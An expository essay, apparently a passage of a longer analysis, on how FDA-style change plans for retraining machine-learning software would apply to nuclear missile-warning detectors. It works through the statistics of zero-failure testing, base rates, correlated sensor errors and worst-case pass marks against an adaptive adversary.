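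Simpson's account is brief, and the program was looking for targets, not rocket plumes, but a warning detector would face both changes he described. The viewing angle would change when a new satellite enters service, and the detector would see many missiles instead of one when an attack begins. The false confidence is more worrying, because an officer at Buckley would have little reason to question a report marked 90 per cent.

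### What a simulated attack can test

Simulation is a legitimate tool, and the FDA mentions artificial data as one way to reduce bias in training. Simulation works best when someone can check it against reality. For example, an engineer who models the plume of a known rocket can compare the model with the next test flight. But a simulated attack also includes an enemy's decisions, such as how many missiles to fire, from where, in what order and at which targets, and for these the builders have to rely on intelligence estimates.

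Hruby and Miller warn that developers could unwittingly build a misunderstanding of an adversary into their rules or data. This could easily happen with software that Hruby and Miller themselves suggest, which would predict where a hypersonic missile is heading by matching its possible paths to probable high-value targets. Somebody has to list those targets, and they will choose the ones they think the enemy would most want to destroy.

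Suppose engineers build software that learns to recognise an attack only from the number of missiles launched within ten minutes. Their real data come from tests and exercises with one to ten launches, all labelled "no attack". They simulate the attacks, each with at least 100 launches, because analysts have told them that the enemy would not open with fewer. A smaller strike, the analysts say, would leave too many American missiles intact. The software learns to report an attack above some threshold between 10 and 100 launches, say 55.

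The engineers then test it on 1,000 new simulated attacks, and it detects every one. When a test of n independent cases has no misses, the true miss rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/n. Here that is 0.3 per cent, so the engineers report a sensitivity of at least 99.7 per cent.

But the enemy actually plans to start with 30 missiles aimed at command centres and radars. The software would output "no attack", so its sensitivity to the real plan is zero. A million more simulated raids would not have revealed this, because none would have contained 30 missiles. The 99.7 per cent measures how well the software agrees with the analysts. A wrong assumption about the route can cause the same failure. If all the simulated missiles cross the Arctic, a perfect score is no evidence that the software would recognise an attack from the south. The Soviet Union deployed a missile for that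 route in the late 1960s.

The engineers could simulate raids of every size. This would cover the case of the 30 missiles but would not help with very small numbers, where attacks and exercises look alike. Suppose the real data contain 20 occasions on which a state launched four missiles within ten minutes, all of them exercises. If the engineers add 5 simulated four-missile attacks, the software will estimate the probability that four launches mean an attack at 5 in 25, or 20 per cent. If they add 50, the estimate will be 50 in 70, or 71 per cent. Whether the software raises an alarm would therefore depend on how many simulated attacks the engineers chose to add.

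Beliefs about an enemy's plan are sometimes right. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Software trained on simulated raids of hundreds of missiles would also have classified the report as false, but it would have done the same if the five missiles had been real. Its score on the simulated raids could not have shown how likely a real five-missile attack was.

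### Keeping test cases apart from training cases

For launch detection, the engineers can keep the test data from the people who train the software, as the FDA wants, but they must treat all recordings of a launch as one case. If two satellites record the same launch, both recordings must go into the same set, or the software will be tested on a launch it was trained on.

The engineers should also withhold entire missile types to test how the detector handles unfamiliar missiles. If the archive covers 20 types and they withhold each in turn, they learn how the detector performs on only 20 unfamiliar types, even if the archive contains thousands of launches. Deciding whether to use a flight for training or testing is harder when a missile has flown only two or three times, because the software cannot learn from any flight the engineers keep for the test.

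Secrecy makes the separation harder to check. Hruby and Miller point out that machine learning has advanced partly because researchers share large data sets openly, whereas defence developers may need data from classified environments. Fewer people are allowed to examine such data, so a duplicated recording or a wrong label is more likely to go unnoticed.

Separation achieves much less for simulated attacks. The engineers can lock away 1,000 simulated raids that no developer has seen, but if the same simulator produced the training raids, both sets contain the same assumptions. In the example above, the test raids were new to the software and still could not reveal the error. A second team could build its own simulator without seeing the first. This would catch programming mistakes and some careless assumptions, but if both teams used the same intelligence estimates, they would probably make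 the same large mistake.

### When a new intelligence estimate changes the test

The FDA's ventilator example shows how strictly a change plan depends on its reference standard. The software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was previously too little data. If the maker checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, as the protocol requires, it may release the update. If the maker has to use a different reference standard, it needs a new application, even though the retraining is still on the list of approved changes.

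If the maker can replace the standard that decides which answers are correct, the FDA no longer knows what a passing result means, even if the new standard is better than the old one.

Suppose the change plan for an attack assessor specifies a set of simulated raids, and the military approves the plan in January. In June, analysts conclude that the enemy might begin with 30 missiles after all. If the engineers keep the January raids, they comply with the plan but test the software against a threat that the analysts no longer expect. If they revise the raids, they change the reference standard and have to apply for approval again. The new estimate is also their reason for retraining the software, so the plan would not cover the updates that commanders want most urgently.

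The planners could try to avoid this by writing "the latest intelligence estimate" into the protocol. The people who approve the plan would then be accepting a test whose contents they cannot examine. If an analyst revised a paragraph about raid sizes, a version of the software that had failed the test could pass it unchanged.

Engineers working on a launch detector can add new cases without changing the standard for labelling them. When a new missile flies, they confirm the launch by radar or other independent evidence, as they did for the old missiles, and add the recording to the collection. Similarly, the alarm's maker can add new patients after the same kind of panel reviews their records. With simulated attacks, however, the estimate supplies both the cases and the labels, so a new estimate changes both.

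### Why officers judging scenarios differ from doctors judging patients

Medical labels are also imperfect. Doctors on a panel disagree, some records are ambiguous, and for some conditions a committee has had to define the disease. The FDA accepts this as long as device makers explain how they will allow for the uncertainty. A supporter of the transfer could reasonably argue that experienced warning officers and intelligence analysts should be able to label attack scenarios on the same terms.

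This argument largely succeeds for launch detection, because the engineers have thousands of real launches and can confirm most of them with evidence at least as good as a panel's opinion. It partly succeeds for identifying missile types. A panel can label the common missiles well and state its doubts about the rest, although it may have only a handful of flights by the newest ones. Both tasks have labelled cases, though how many a test needs is a separate problem.

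Attack assessment differs from medical diagnosis, however skilled the officers are. Doctors on a panel judge a patient whose condition does not depend on their opinion. The patient later recovers or gets worse, and new laboratory results may arrive. If the maker compares 200 of the panel's cases with this later evidence and finds ten wrong labels, it can allow for an error rate of about 5 per cent in its test. Even when a committee has defined the disease, the later course of the illness shows whether the definition picks out people who need treatment.

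The writer of an invented scenario has already decided whether it is an attack. The panel can guess what the writer had in mind, or say whether the scenario seems plausible. If nine officers out of ten agree, it may be because they took the same courses and read the same estimates, and no later event will show whether the tenth was right. Historians sometimes find an enemy's old war plans in an archive, which can reveal how good past estimates were. But such plans become available decades too late for the update, and the present enemy may plan differently.

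A panel of officers could still be useful if it judged real launches. The engineers could show the panel a recording of an actual space launch or missile test, stop it after three minutes, and ask what warning the data justified at that point. The answers would indicate whether the software raises the alarm when competent officers would not, and the engineers would know what each rocket turned out to be. None of the launches was an attack on North America, so the panel could help measure needless alarms but not missed attacks.

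## Setting pass marks when attacks almost never occur

The maker of the intensive-care alarm could complete the performance evaluation component of its change plan because about 250 deteriorations were enough to compare two versions. The engineers of a warning detector can write down pass marks just as easily, but pass marks for detecting attacks are not useful, because no test of practical length could show whether a new version meets them.

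### How many attacks a test would need

The shortest convincing test is one in which the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose a detector's true sensitivity is s, and the engineers run it on N attacks, each of which it has the same independent chance of detecting. The chance that it detects all of them is s^N. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of detecting ten attacks out of ten, so a perfect score on ten attacks is weak evidence that it is any better than that. The engineers therefore choose N so that a detector no better than the pass mark would get a perfect score at most 5 per cent of the time:

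s^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln s

For a sensitivity of 90 per cent the result is 28.4, so the engineers need 29 attacks without a miss. For 99 per cent it is 298.1, so they need 299. After such a test they can claim the sensitivity with 95 per cent confidence.

There have been no nuclear attacks on North America, so the number of real attacks to test against, N, is zero. A detector's chance of catching all N attacks is its sensitivity raised to the power N, which is 1 when N is zero. A detector with a sensitivity of 1 per cent is therefore as certain to pass as one with a sensitivity of 99 per cent, and the record cannot rule out any sensitivity. Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with data, lead to the same conclusion. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the formula for an observer with no prior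 opinion. After n successes in n trials, the observer should expect the next trial to succeed with a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 299 successes, that is 99.7 per cent. With no trials, it stays at one half, the observer's starting estimate.

Even with enough cases, a test that allows no misses will often fail a good detector. A detector with a true sensitivity of 99.5 per cent, which is above the pass mark, would pass the 299-attack test only 22 per cent of the time. The engineers could allow one miss, but they would then need 473 attacks.

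Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same formula to software that estimates whether a shopper is old enough to buy restricted goods. They set the software's threshold just high enough to catch every minor in the test, then count how many adults it lets through unchecked. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is, so a change plan should fix the threshold before testing. In a simulation with 600 minors, a single bad estimate pushed the threshold to almost 27 years, and only 71 per cent of adults got through. With 1,500 minors and no such outlier, the threshold was about 25 and 77 per cent got through. One faint launch in a test set could shift a warning detector's threshold in the same way and greatly increase its false reports.

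The formula also assumes that all cases are equally hard, but among minors, a 17-year-old passes for an adult more easily than a 12-year-old. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a rule of thumb. In attack warning, the assumption that cases are independent is just as doubtful. If 200 missiles leave one country within ten minutes, the same satellites observe them all through the same weather, and a detector that misses one will probably miss others. The engineers should count such a salvo as far fewer than 200 trials for a detector, and as a single trial for an attack assessor.

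### How long a test for false alarms would take

The engineers do have data on false alarms, because the detector could have wrongly reported an attack on any day without one. Suppose the pass mark is at most one false attack report a century. If false reports occur at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). With r at 0.01, this chance falls to 5 per cent after about 300 years, so the engineers need about 300 years without a false report to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets the pass mark. If one false report occurs during the test, they need about 474 years in all.

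Replaying ten years of recordings through a new version could take only a few days, but the recordings would still contain only ten years of solar glare, aurora and rocket launches. If the new version produced no false attack reports in the replay, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one every three years. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if a system has run for some period without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that it will run as long again. By their method, ten years without a false attack report would imply about a 9 per cent chance of another hundred years without one.

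Other industries shorten such tests by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes a computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would have to run for more than a million years to produce one expected failure, and 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years. Copies help when each meets different conditions, as aircraft in a fleet do, but ten copies of a warning detector would all observe the same sky and make the same mistakes at the same moment. Counting each satellite separately doesn't help either. For a system of ten satellites to meet the mark, each could produce only a tenth as many false reports. Engineers would then need ten times as many satellite-years of testing, which ten satellites would again take 300 years to collect.

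The engineers should also state the false alarm rate per year, not per image. A detector that examines 100,000 images a day and wrongly reports an attack in one image in a million is 99.9999 per cent accurate on images without attacks, but it raises a false alarm every ten days on average.

The table compares pass marks for launches and for attacks. It assumes about 144 usable, independent launches a month, based on the Russian defence ministry's count for 2025. This is optimistic, since many of those launches may have come in salvos.

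| Pass mark, at 95 per cent confidence | Evidence needed without an error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 99% of launches | 299 launches | About two months |
| Detects 99.9% of launches | 2,995 launches | About 21 months |
| At most one false launch report a month | 3 months of data | Three months |
| At most one false attack report a century | 300 years of data | 300 years |
| Detects 90% of attacks | 29 attacks | Unknown, as none has occurred |
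| Detects 99% of attacks | 299 attacks | Unknown, as none has occurred |

For a launch detector, then, the engineers could fill in this component much as the alarm's maker does.

A change plan can't make up for the lack of attack data by replacing an absolute pass mark for detecting attacks with a requirement that the new version be no worse than the old one. That comparison depends on attacks the two versions classify differently, and the archive contains no attacks. Even if the versions agree on every recorded launch, they could still disagree on the first real attack.

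### Software too reliable to verify by testing

Engineers of aircraft controls and reactor protection systems have argued about untestable pass marks since at least the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion, that no feasible amount of testing can show that software will almost never fail. Fixing faults as the test finds them does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

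The pass marks for attack warning are not especially strict. Butler and Finelli call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. One false attack report a century is about one in 900,000 hours, which falls in the range they call moderate. A sensitivity of 99 per cent means one failure in 100 demands, where each demand is an attack. British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, do not let designers assume fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. The failure rate required in aviation is too low for even long tests to confirm, whereas the more modest sensitivity required in attack warning cannot be confirmed because attacks almost never occur.

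Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month in service but needs only a tenth of a second to process it, 16 days of testing could be enough even for an ultrareliable system. An attack assessor seems to fit, since it would seldom face a serious case and could answer each one in a moment. However, somebody has to know the correct answer to every test input, and for a simulated attack that is the person who wrote the scenario. Looking back at Butler and Finelli's paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that engineers can now simulate very long tests, so the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether each answer is right.

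Another reply is to combine tests with other evidence. For systems that never fail during testing, Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, recommends Bayesian methods because they let engineers include simulations and expert opinion in the calculation. This is probably the best argument for giving an attack detector a reliability figure. But Botts is concerned with systems that have passed many tests, and an attack detector has never faced a real attack. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also relies on failure-free operation to build confidence. With no trials, the calculation only returns the expert opinion that engineers put into it. Littlewood and Strigini show that even a real test may add little. If engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, they must already believe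 in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method for learned components that run in shadow mode, processing real data without affecting the system. Engineers divide the conditions of use into situations and keep a separate failure estimate for each. New evidence changes the estimate only for the situations in which it may have arisen. Years of quiet service could therefore give engineers strong evidence about how a warning detector performs on quiet nights and during single test launches, but their estimate for a mass attack would stay where they first set it.

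Retraining also weakens any evidence gathered on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They know of no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time. If a detector were retrained every year, no version would have more than a year of live evidence. Littlewood and Strigini prefer small changes whose effects on the whole program are easy to understand. An engineer can replace one rule in a conventional program and leave the others alone, but retraining a neural network may change its response to any input.

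Writers since then have qualified the conclusion without overturning it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini themselves reject the idea, which others had drawn from their paper, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The reliability that engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They also accept that society may choose to use a system before anyone can prove it safe enough, provided that people treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence to justify it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive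 analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and does not attribute this to dishonesty. An approval board for warning software should therefore expect some of the figures it receives to be wrong, even when the people who produced them are honest.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing cannot establish a low enough bound on failure rates for systems such as aircraft controls, but questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. Designers can require less reliability from each component if a separate mechanism catches its errors. In attack warning, that mechanism is the second kind of sensor, and its value depends on how likely an attack was before either sensor reported anything.

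### What an alarm means on a calm day and in a crisis

Suppose the engineers somehow knew that a detector had a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on any day without an attack. These figures are invented, and the false alarm rate is generous: one in about 274 years, although officers in the United States or the Soviet Union received false reports of an attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The probability that an alarm is true also depends on p, the chance of an attack on that day. Bayes' rule gives

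P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p ÷ [0.99p + 0.00001(1 − p)]

On a calm day, the chance of an attack, p, might be 1 in 10 million. Over ten million such days, the detector would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, one true alarm, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be true. In a severe crisis, p might be 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 such days there would be about 100 attacks, and the same detector would detect about 99 of them and produce about one false alarm, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be true.

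A change plan therefore cannot sensibly contain a pass mark for positive predictive value, although this is the figure a commander most needs. In a hospital, the maker of the alarm can estimate the base rate by counting how many patients deteriorate, but testing a warning detector gives no information about p, the base rate of attack. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, assessments of the risk of nuclear war usually rest on intuition. The laboratory suggests more rigorous methods, including historical case studies and structured questioning of experts, but these still produce judgements rather than counts.

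Some analysts accept this and include the judgement openly in the calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the probability of an attack as a degree of belief that each imperfect radar or satellite signal raises or lowers. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits Pearl Harbor, offers intelligence analysts a model for tracking a threat over time and deciding when to alert their leaders. The model weighs a false alert against a missed one and allows for the time that response plans require. Officers already do something similar informally. Sankaran (2019) explains in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that NORAD assesses satellite and radar data in the light of current intelligence. But if a commander starts with p at 1 in 1,000 when the real danger is 1 in 100,000, the calculation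 will give a 99 per cent probability that the alarm is real, when it should give about 50 per cent.

Crises may also change the false alarm rate. An adversary on high alert may hold exercises, move missiles and launch more test rockets, any of which could confuse an attack assessor. If the daily chance of a false alarm rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, only about half of the alarms in a crisis would be real. Dangerous crises have been few and short, so the engineers have little data to check how the false alarm rate changes.

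The same arithmetic is familiar in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network that generates a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so about 20 records in the million are signs of an attack. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, a detector that recognises all 20 can raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 100,000 of the other records. If it raises them on 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms are true, and Axelsson expects the security officer to stop responding. He concludes that the false alarm rate limits such a detector more than its sensitivity does.

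If the detector's sensitivity were 50 per cent instead of 99, an alarm in the crisis would still be true 98 per cent of the time. Sensitivity, which nobody can measure, therefore has little effect on whether to believe an alarm. But it greatly affects whether an attack will set one off, and so how far a commander can trust the absence of an alarm. Falcone and colleagues warn that operators will overestimate the accuracy of a system that correctly reports "no attack" day after day.

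Axelsson's network also has two intrusions every day. He admits that his probabilities are subjective but suggests that researchers could replace them with observed frequencies, which they cannot do for nuclear attacks. He softened his claim slightly in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, where he calls the necessary false alarm rate unattainable only "perhaps in some cases".

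In later work on computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes managing the problem with rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. A commander with less than thirty minutes has little time to wait, unless the government changes what an alarm can trigger. Falcone and colleagues propose such a change, letting the president respond to a warning with a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proved false. This would reduce the harm a false alarm could do, even if the detector did not improve.

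*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) recommends that researchers study false alarms as closely as correct detections. This advice carries over well to nuclear attack warning. Sankaran suggests training software on past false nuclear alerts and using them as benchmarks for new ones. Any change plan should include these alerts as test cases because they are real events with known answers. However, there are too few of them to estimate a false alarm rate, and a detector that correctly handles the causes of the 1979 and 1983 false alerts may still fail on a cause nobody has seen.

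### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks, and repeats a false alarm from the satellites once in 1,000 times. On a calm day, the chances are

attack, and both sensors report it: 0.0000001 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 9.8 in 100 million

no attack, but both sensors report one: 0.00001 × 0.001 = 1 in 100 million

An alarm from both sensors is therefore true about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the satellites alone. But the pair misses about two attacks in 100, while the satellites alone miss one.

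Now suppose the satellites and radar share some errors, so that the radar confirms a tenth of the satellites' false alarms. The chance of a false alarm from both rises to 100 in 100 million, and an alarm from both is true only about 9 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect at different levels of danger.

| Daily chance of attack | Satellites alone | Both sensors, 1 false alarm in 1,000 repeated | Both sensors, 1 in 10 repeated |
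|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The engineers could not find out by testing which of the last two columns applied. To show that the radar repeats at most one false alarm in 1,000, they would need 2,995 satellite false alarms, none of them repeated by the radar. At one false alarm every 100,000 days, this would take about 820,000 years. Ruling out a rate of one in ten would still take 29 false alarms, or nearly 8,000 years. They could lower the alarm threshold to collect false alarms faster, but they would then be measuring how often the radar repeats false alarms caused by weak signals, and that rate may differ for strong signals.

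Butler and Finelli show how wrong such an extrapolation can be. If three versions of a program each failed once in 10,000 hours, with shared failures once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Confidence in two sensors therefore comes less from tests than from the fact that they work on different physical principles. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter's 1987 analysis held that redundant sensors are very unlikely to produce a false report on the same day, but that the system "may defeat itself" if they share a failure mode.

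The argument from physics does not extend to the software behind the sensors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than independent failures would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

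A single learned component that processes both data streams can create shared errors more directly. Suppose engineers train one neural network on infrared images and radar returns together, and in nearly all the missile examples a bright plume comes before a clear radar track. The network can learn to treat a bright plume as evidence that a doubtful radar return is a missile. Usually that makes it more accurate. But if sunlight produces a false plume while the radar is picking up a little noise, the network may classify the noise as a track, and the officers see two confirmations caused by one mistake. Giving the network separate outputs for infrared and radar does not prevent this if both outputs depend on the same internal calculations. A wrong label or a corrupted file in one retraining run can also affect how the network handles both streams.

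A retrained network could therefore pass its tests for sensitivity and false alarms on each stream even though its rate of shared errors had risen from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Engineers can partly check for this by combining recordings of solar glare with radar recordings from quiet days and confirming that the radar output is the same with or without the glare. They can create thousands of these combinations, enough to use the zero-failure rule. The result would cover only the kinds of glare and noise in the archive. Separate programs would not need this check, because the radar program would never receive the infrared data.

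Officers' behaviour could make matters worse. Richter and Tom think operators short of time may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

### Why enriched test sets work for rare diseases

The best objection to the discouraging figures for attacks comes from medicine, which has an established way to evaluate tests for rare conditions. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, researchers would have to test about three million randomly chosen people to find 299 patients. Instead, they recruit 299 people already known to have the disease from specialist clinics. The resulting test set is enriched, meaning that it has a much larger share of patients than the population does.

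Axelsson introduces his argument with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of a group who all have a disease and for 99 per cent of a group who are all free of it. The researchers measure the two error rates on groups they have assembled, obtain the base rate from elsewhere, and combine the three figures with Bayes' rule. Assembling the groups does not distort sensitivity, because sensitivity describes only how the test performs on people who have the disease. Rarity alone therefore does not prevent researchers from measuring sensitivity.

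The method works only if there are patients to study. Even a rare disease that affects one in 10,000 people has 6,000 patients in a country of 60 million. Doctors must also have confirmed the diagnosis without using the new test, and the recruited patients must resemble those on whom the test will be used. If researchers recruit from clinics that mostly treat advanced cases, the measured sensitivity may be too high for people with early disease. Finally, researchers need to know the base rate, which health authorities can estimate by counting patients.

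An attack assessor meets none of these conditions. Engineers can fill the test set with simulated attacks, but they have no real ones to check the simulations against, so the test would show only whether the software recognises simulations. If a real attack did occur, the engineers would have one case, and detecting it would rule out only sensitivities below 5 per cent.

Enrichment works well for launch detection. The engineers can include every available flight of an uncommon missile, so that common types don't dominate the score, and they should set a separate pass mark for each type. The newest missiles have few flights to test on, so even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty. If a missile has flown five times and the detector found all five launches, the zero-failure rule lets the engineers claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the detector's sensitivity to that missile is at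 least 55 per cent.

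## Retraining and testing against an adversary who adapts

Engineers have enough recorded launches to test a launch detector, at least for missiles that fly often. But a good test score is useful only if the detector performs as well after release. Its input data drift over time, as the intensive-care alarm's do, but they also change because foreign states choose which missiles to build and fire, sometimes with the detector in mind.

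### When to start retraining

A change plan has to specify what triggers retraining. Engineers could use all the triggers the FDA suggests for a launch detector. They could retrain it every year, after every 500 newly confirmed launches, or whenever the background in the satellite images changes by more than a stated amount.

A drift trigger would miss some of the most dangerous changes. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks, separates data drift, where familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift can make a detector's decisions wrong even when the observed data look the same as before. A hospital that admits more elderly patients can see the change in its records within weeks, but a general staff's decision to open a war with a different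 missile may not show up in infrared data until the war begins.

The engineers could add intelligence reports to the list of triggers for retraining. A report that a state had changed its weapons or plans would start retraining but would not affect whether the new version passed its test. If the report were wrong, the engineers would have wasted some work, which is much less serious than building a wrong estimate into the test. An enemy might also try to corrupt the training data, and Hruby and Miller want developers to test for this before deploying the software.

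### Natural drift and deliberate change

Developers of malware detectors deal with both kinds of change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a distinction between malware that evolves naturally, as its writers fix errors and add functions, and malware that they alter to escape detection. Either can make a detector less accurate, but only the second depends on what the detector misses.

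Suppose the intensive-care alarm detects 99 per cent of deteriorations in patients without pacemakers but only 50 per cent in patients with them, who make up a tenth of the total. Its average sensitivity is 94.1 per cent. If an ageing population raises the share of pacemaker patients to 12 per cent, the average falls to 93.1 per cent, so last year's test score is wrong by about one point. The score was still a good prediction because the share of pacemaker patients changes for reasons unrelated to the alarm's errors, and slowly enough for the maker to test again.

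According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise them until the tools find nothing. New malware will then contain more of what the detectors missed, so a detector will probably score higher on old malware than it would on new malware. The same could happen to a launch detector if an enemy learned which launches it tends to miss.

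### An update that passes its test

Suppose an enemy could attack with two types of missile, A and B. The engineers test their detector on recorded launches, of which 90 per cent are type A and 10 per cent type B, because type A flies more often. The old version detects 99 per cent of type A and 50 per cent of type B. The retrained version detects 99.9 per cent and 40 per cent. The averages are

old version: 0.90 × 99 + 0.10 × 50 = 94.1 per cent

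new version: 0.90 × 99.9 + 0.10 × 40 = 93.9 per cent

The loss is 0.2 points, so with enough launches in the test, the update easily passes a non-inferiority margin of 5 points. It would also pass the standard in the FDA's intensive-care example, where the maker compares mean sensitivity with the baseline. The detector now misses one type A launch in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but if an enemy attacks with type B, the chance of detection is now 40 per cent instead of 50.

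Natural drift would rarely expose this weakness. If type B makes up a share w of future launches, the update's loss in percentage points is

10w − 0.9(1 − w)

This exceeds 5 points only when w is above 54 per cent. In a hospital, the share of pacemaker patients would have to rise from a tenth to more than half, and staff would notice long before that. But an enemy can raise the share of type B to 100 per cent on the first day of a war.

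Models trained for a good average sometimes fail badly on small groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which such models had moderate average accuracy but close to zero accuracy on the worst group. One established method of training for unfavourable conditions did even worse on some tasks. The paper's proposed method reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on average and 61.3 per cent on the worst group in one test on the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records. The problem is therefore at least partly treatable, provided that developers measure each group separately.

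### Pass marks for the worst case

Let λ be the share of type B in an enemy's attack, which the enemy can set anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of missiles that the software detects is

(1 − λ) × (sensitivity to A) + λ × (sensitivity to B)

This is a weighted average, so its minimum is the lower of the two sensitivities, which it reaches when the enemy uses only the missile the software detects less well. With any number of missile types, the worst case is still the lowest sensitivity to any one type. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step for groups of patients who have had different medical tests, where the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

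For any mixture, the loss from an update is likewise a weighted average of the losses on each type, so if no type loses more than 5 points, no mixture can. This suggests putting two pass marks in the change plan for each type of missile: a minimum sensitivity and a non-inferiority margin. The table compares the update with two other possible versions.

| Version | Type A | Type B | Average in the test set | Largest loss on one type |
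|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 99% | 50% | 94.1% | – |
| Update 1 | 99.9% | 40% | 93.9% | 10 points |
| Update 2 | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 90% | 70% | 88.0% | 9 points |

Updates 1 and 2 both pass a test of the average, and Update 1 ranks higher. Only Update 2 passes a test that sets a margin for each type. If the board looked only at the lowest sensitivity, it would choose Update 3, although that version misses ten times as many type A launches as the old one. Update 3 would be the best choice against an enemy who knew the detector's weakness and had plenty of type B missiles, but a poor one against an enemy who had mostly type A.

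The FDA's template already includes a question about which high-risk subgroups makers need to test. For a warning detector, however, the results for those subgroups would have to determine whether an update passes, not just be included in the analysis.

### What worst-case pass marks cost

Each type needs a test of its own. If the old and new versions disagree on 10 per cent of type B launches, the formula used for the alarm gives

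n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 420

With 144 usable launches a month, a tenth of them type B, the engineers would need about 29 months to record 420 type B launches. Testing the average with 6 per cent disagreement would take less than two months. An archive with many type B launches would shorten the wait, but a 5-point margin is meaningless for a missile that has flown only five times.

Separate tests also make a good update more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a plan lists 20 types, and an update is exactly as good as the old version on all of them. If the update has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 12 per cent chance of passing all 20. To raise that overall chance to about 90 per cent, the engineers would need roughly twice as many launches of every type.

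Developers who protect a model against the worst case usually give up some ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the resistant models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Among exact design matches, the range was 4 to 14 points. The loss of accuracy can therefore be large, but these figures do not predict its size for a launch detector, where an attacker chooses between missiles rather than altering individual images.

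In theory, the loss of accuracy from making a model robust is also limited. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that if a model is flexible enough, the boundary between its two answers can stay close to the best possible boundary even when the model is robust. The distance between the boundaries grows at most in proportion to how much an adversary can alter an input, or to the square root of that amount in less regular cases. This is reassuring when alterations are small, but an enemy who switches to a different missile makes a large one.

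*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) describes worst-case methods as a trade-off between performance and robustness, and shows how to calculate a range of solutions that balance the two differently. Before anyone sets a pass mark, the engineers could use such a range to show the board how much type A sensitivity would fall for each extra point of type B sensitivity.

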